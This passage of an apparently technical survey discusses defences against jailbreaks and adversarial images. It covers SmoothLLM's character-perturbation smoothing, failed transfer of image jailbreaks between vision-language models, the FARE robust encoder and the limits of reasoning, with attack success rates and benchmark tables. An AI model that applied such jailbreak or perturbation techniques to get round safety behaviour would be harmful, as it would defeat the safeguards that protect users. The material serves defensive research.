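To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the adversarial string is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. For example, suppose half of a 200-character prompt is adversarial and k = 8. If SmoothLLM changes 20 characters at random in each copy, about 10 of the changes fall in the adversarial half on average, and at least eight fall there in nearly 90% of copies. With ten copies, the chance of a harmless response is above 99.9%.

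Unlike the Gaussian smoothing theorem, SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how the attack behaves. It holds only for k-unstable strings, and the operator can't know whether the next attacker's string will be k-unstable. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models. As more characters changed, the attack success rate fell roughly exponentially but levelled off above zero, at 1.3% in one fitted curve and 4.3% in another.

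They replace the assumption with a weaker one: once at least k characters have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k characters of the string change)

In the paper's example, an operator who measures ε = 0.05 at k = 6 needs about ten copies for a 95% chance of stopping the attack.

I would call the result a forecast instead of a certificate.

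Its value of ε comes from measuring known attacks, so a new attack could invalidate it. The average success rate can also mislead. Suppose one attack string in twenty still works after every change, and the other nineteen fail after any change. The average success rate is 5%, but adding more copies won't stop that one string, because it works on all of them.

In Robey and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of attacks that use gibberish strings from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. It only halved the success rate of an attack written in fluent language on Vicuna and GPT-4. An adaptive attack did no better than one that ignored the defence, but in work on image models, such a result has often meant that the adaptive attack was weak.

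SmoothLLM also makes the model less capable. When it changed 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that most related defences need a second language model to paraphrase prompts or judge responses, which requires more computation and gives the operator another model to defend.

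### Whether image perturbations transfer between vision-language models

Many vision-language models use an image encoder, often CLIP's, to turn a picture into a list of numbers. A small connector network then converts those numbers into a form the language model can process alongside the text. An attacker can perturb the pixels with PGD, so these models might seem as exposed to transfer attacks as image classifiers.

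Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open models to test whether images optimised to make some models comply with harmful requests also worked on others. The images always worked on the models used to make them, even on eight at once. They hardly ever worked on other models, even those that shared an encoder or language model with the original ones.

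Transfer improved only between nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and one received extra training data, the harmfulness score on the target rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model the image was perturbed to attack. Perturbing an image to attack eight close relatives of the target usually raised the target's score close to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim transfer attacks are impossible.

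*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* argues that image attacks transfer poorly between vision-language models because each model's connector learns its own representation of images. An image attack therefore affects the language model much like a perturbation of its activations. If two models' representations differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, an activation perturbation moved from one to the other keeps on average about √(2/(πH)) of its effect, ignoring the sign, or 1.2% when H is 4,096. When the researchers optimised the connector's output directly instead of the image, the attack did transfer. An attacker who can only upload images would still have to find one that produces that output.

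Untargeted attacks, which only need to make the answer wrong, transfer much better than targeted ones, as they do between image classifiers. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, perturbed photographs to ruin one model's captions, and the same images also ruined another model's captions. Both models used the same CLIP encoder, which probably helped the attack transfer. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 misclassified 46% of images that researchers had perturbed using other models.

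### Adversarially trained image encoders

An operator can adversarially train the image encoder and leave the language model alone. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to match perturbed ImageNet pictures to their class names. This distorts how the encoder represents everything else, and the language model depends on those representations. Schlarmann and colleagues use no labels. Their method, FARE, trains the new encoder φ to give a perturbed image the same representation that the original encoder φ₀ gives the clean one:

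min over φ of E[ max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The operator can then swap in the new encoder without retraining anything else. Training the encoder took about 0.2% of the computation originally used to train CLIP.

The table shows caption quality as CIDEr scores, which compare the models' captions with captions written by people. The attack budget is 4/255. In the transfer attack, the researchers attacked each model with perturbations made on the other model with its ordinary encoder.

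| Model | Encoder | Clean | Transferred | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | Ordinary CLIP | 79.7 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| OpenFlamingo | FARE, trained at 2/255 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 19.5 |
| OpenFlamingo | FARE, trained at 4/255 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 22.8 |
| LLaVA | Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA | FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 115.9 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA | FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 108.8 | 40.9 |

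With FARE, the transferred perturbations did no measurable harm. Some scores rose, because the attacks used 500 images and the clean test used the full set. White-box attacks still did great damage. A surrogate with the same adversarial training might do more harm than an ordinary one, as it did against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but Schlarmann and colleagues didn't try one. They have published their robust encoders, so an attacker could use one as the surrogate. If the operator deploys the same encoder, the attack would be much closer to white-box.

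FARE did better at preventing outputs chosen by the attacker. A white-box attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255 made LLaVA produce the attacker's sentence in all 150 trials when it used its ordinary encoder, but in none of the 150 when it used an encoder trained with FARE at the same budget.

A robust encoder lowers accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, retrained FARE on a smaller set of images and tested it in LLaVA. Average accuracy on questions about images fell from 55.3% to 48.1%, but accuracy on questions that require reading text in the image fell from 45.3% to 26.4%. Letters consist of fine detail, which a robust encoder may learn to ignore. Accuracy under attack at 4/255 averaged 23.6%, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary encoder. Wang and colleagues'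 own method, which also trains on captions, raised accuracy under attack by only about one more point.

More extensive adversarial training helps far more, as it did for image classifiers. McDonald and colleagues compare FARE with Delta2, a version of LLaVA whose developers used adversarial training for both the encoder, on web-scale data, and the later instruction tuning. Under white-box attack at 4/255, Delta2 averaged 61.5 across two captioning and two question-answering tests, compared with 20.1 for FARE.

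### When extra reasoning helps

A model can also spend more computation on each answer, for instance by reasoning in writing before it replies. Earlier work found that longer reasoning made language models more robust to many text attacks. Longer reasoning helped little against transferred image perturbations, where the most reasoning tested lowered o1's error only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input, which depends on its training.

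They tested this on 200 images that other researchers had perturbed at 16/255 using several surrogate models. The table shows the models' classification accuracy when they answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning. The first three models chose among 30 labels and the last two among 1,000.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
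| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 billion parameters | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

McDonald and colleagues report that reasoning significantly improved accuracy on attacked images only for the two adversarially trained models. This overstates the contrast, because ordinary LLaVA gained 6.5 points and the adversarially trained FARE gained 9.5, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 images. The comparison with clean images is more convincing, because all three ordinary models gained at least 4.5 points less from reasoning on attacked images than on clean ones, while the two robust models gained as much or slightly more. The results for Llama and Qwen also show that size alone gives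 little protection from transferred perturbations.

In another experiment, InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, gained little from thousands of tokens of reasoning until the researchers gave its encoder FARE-style training.

They also tried white-box attacks at 64/255 while repeating, up to five times, an instruction to trust the text over the image. The average number of PGD steps needed rose from 25 to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA. The step count measures the attacker's effort, and 63 steps still take little compute.

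An operator choosing between the two measures should prioritise the FARE encoder over reasoning. On the transferred images, LLaVA with FARE scored 56.0% when answering directly, while ordinary LLaVA scored 44.5% even with reasoning. FARE does lower accuracy on clean images by eight percentage points when the model answers directly.
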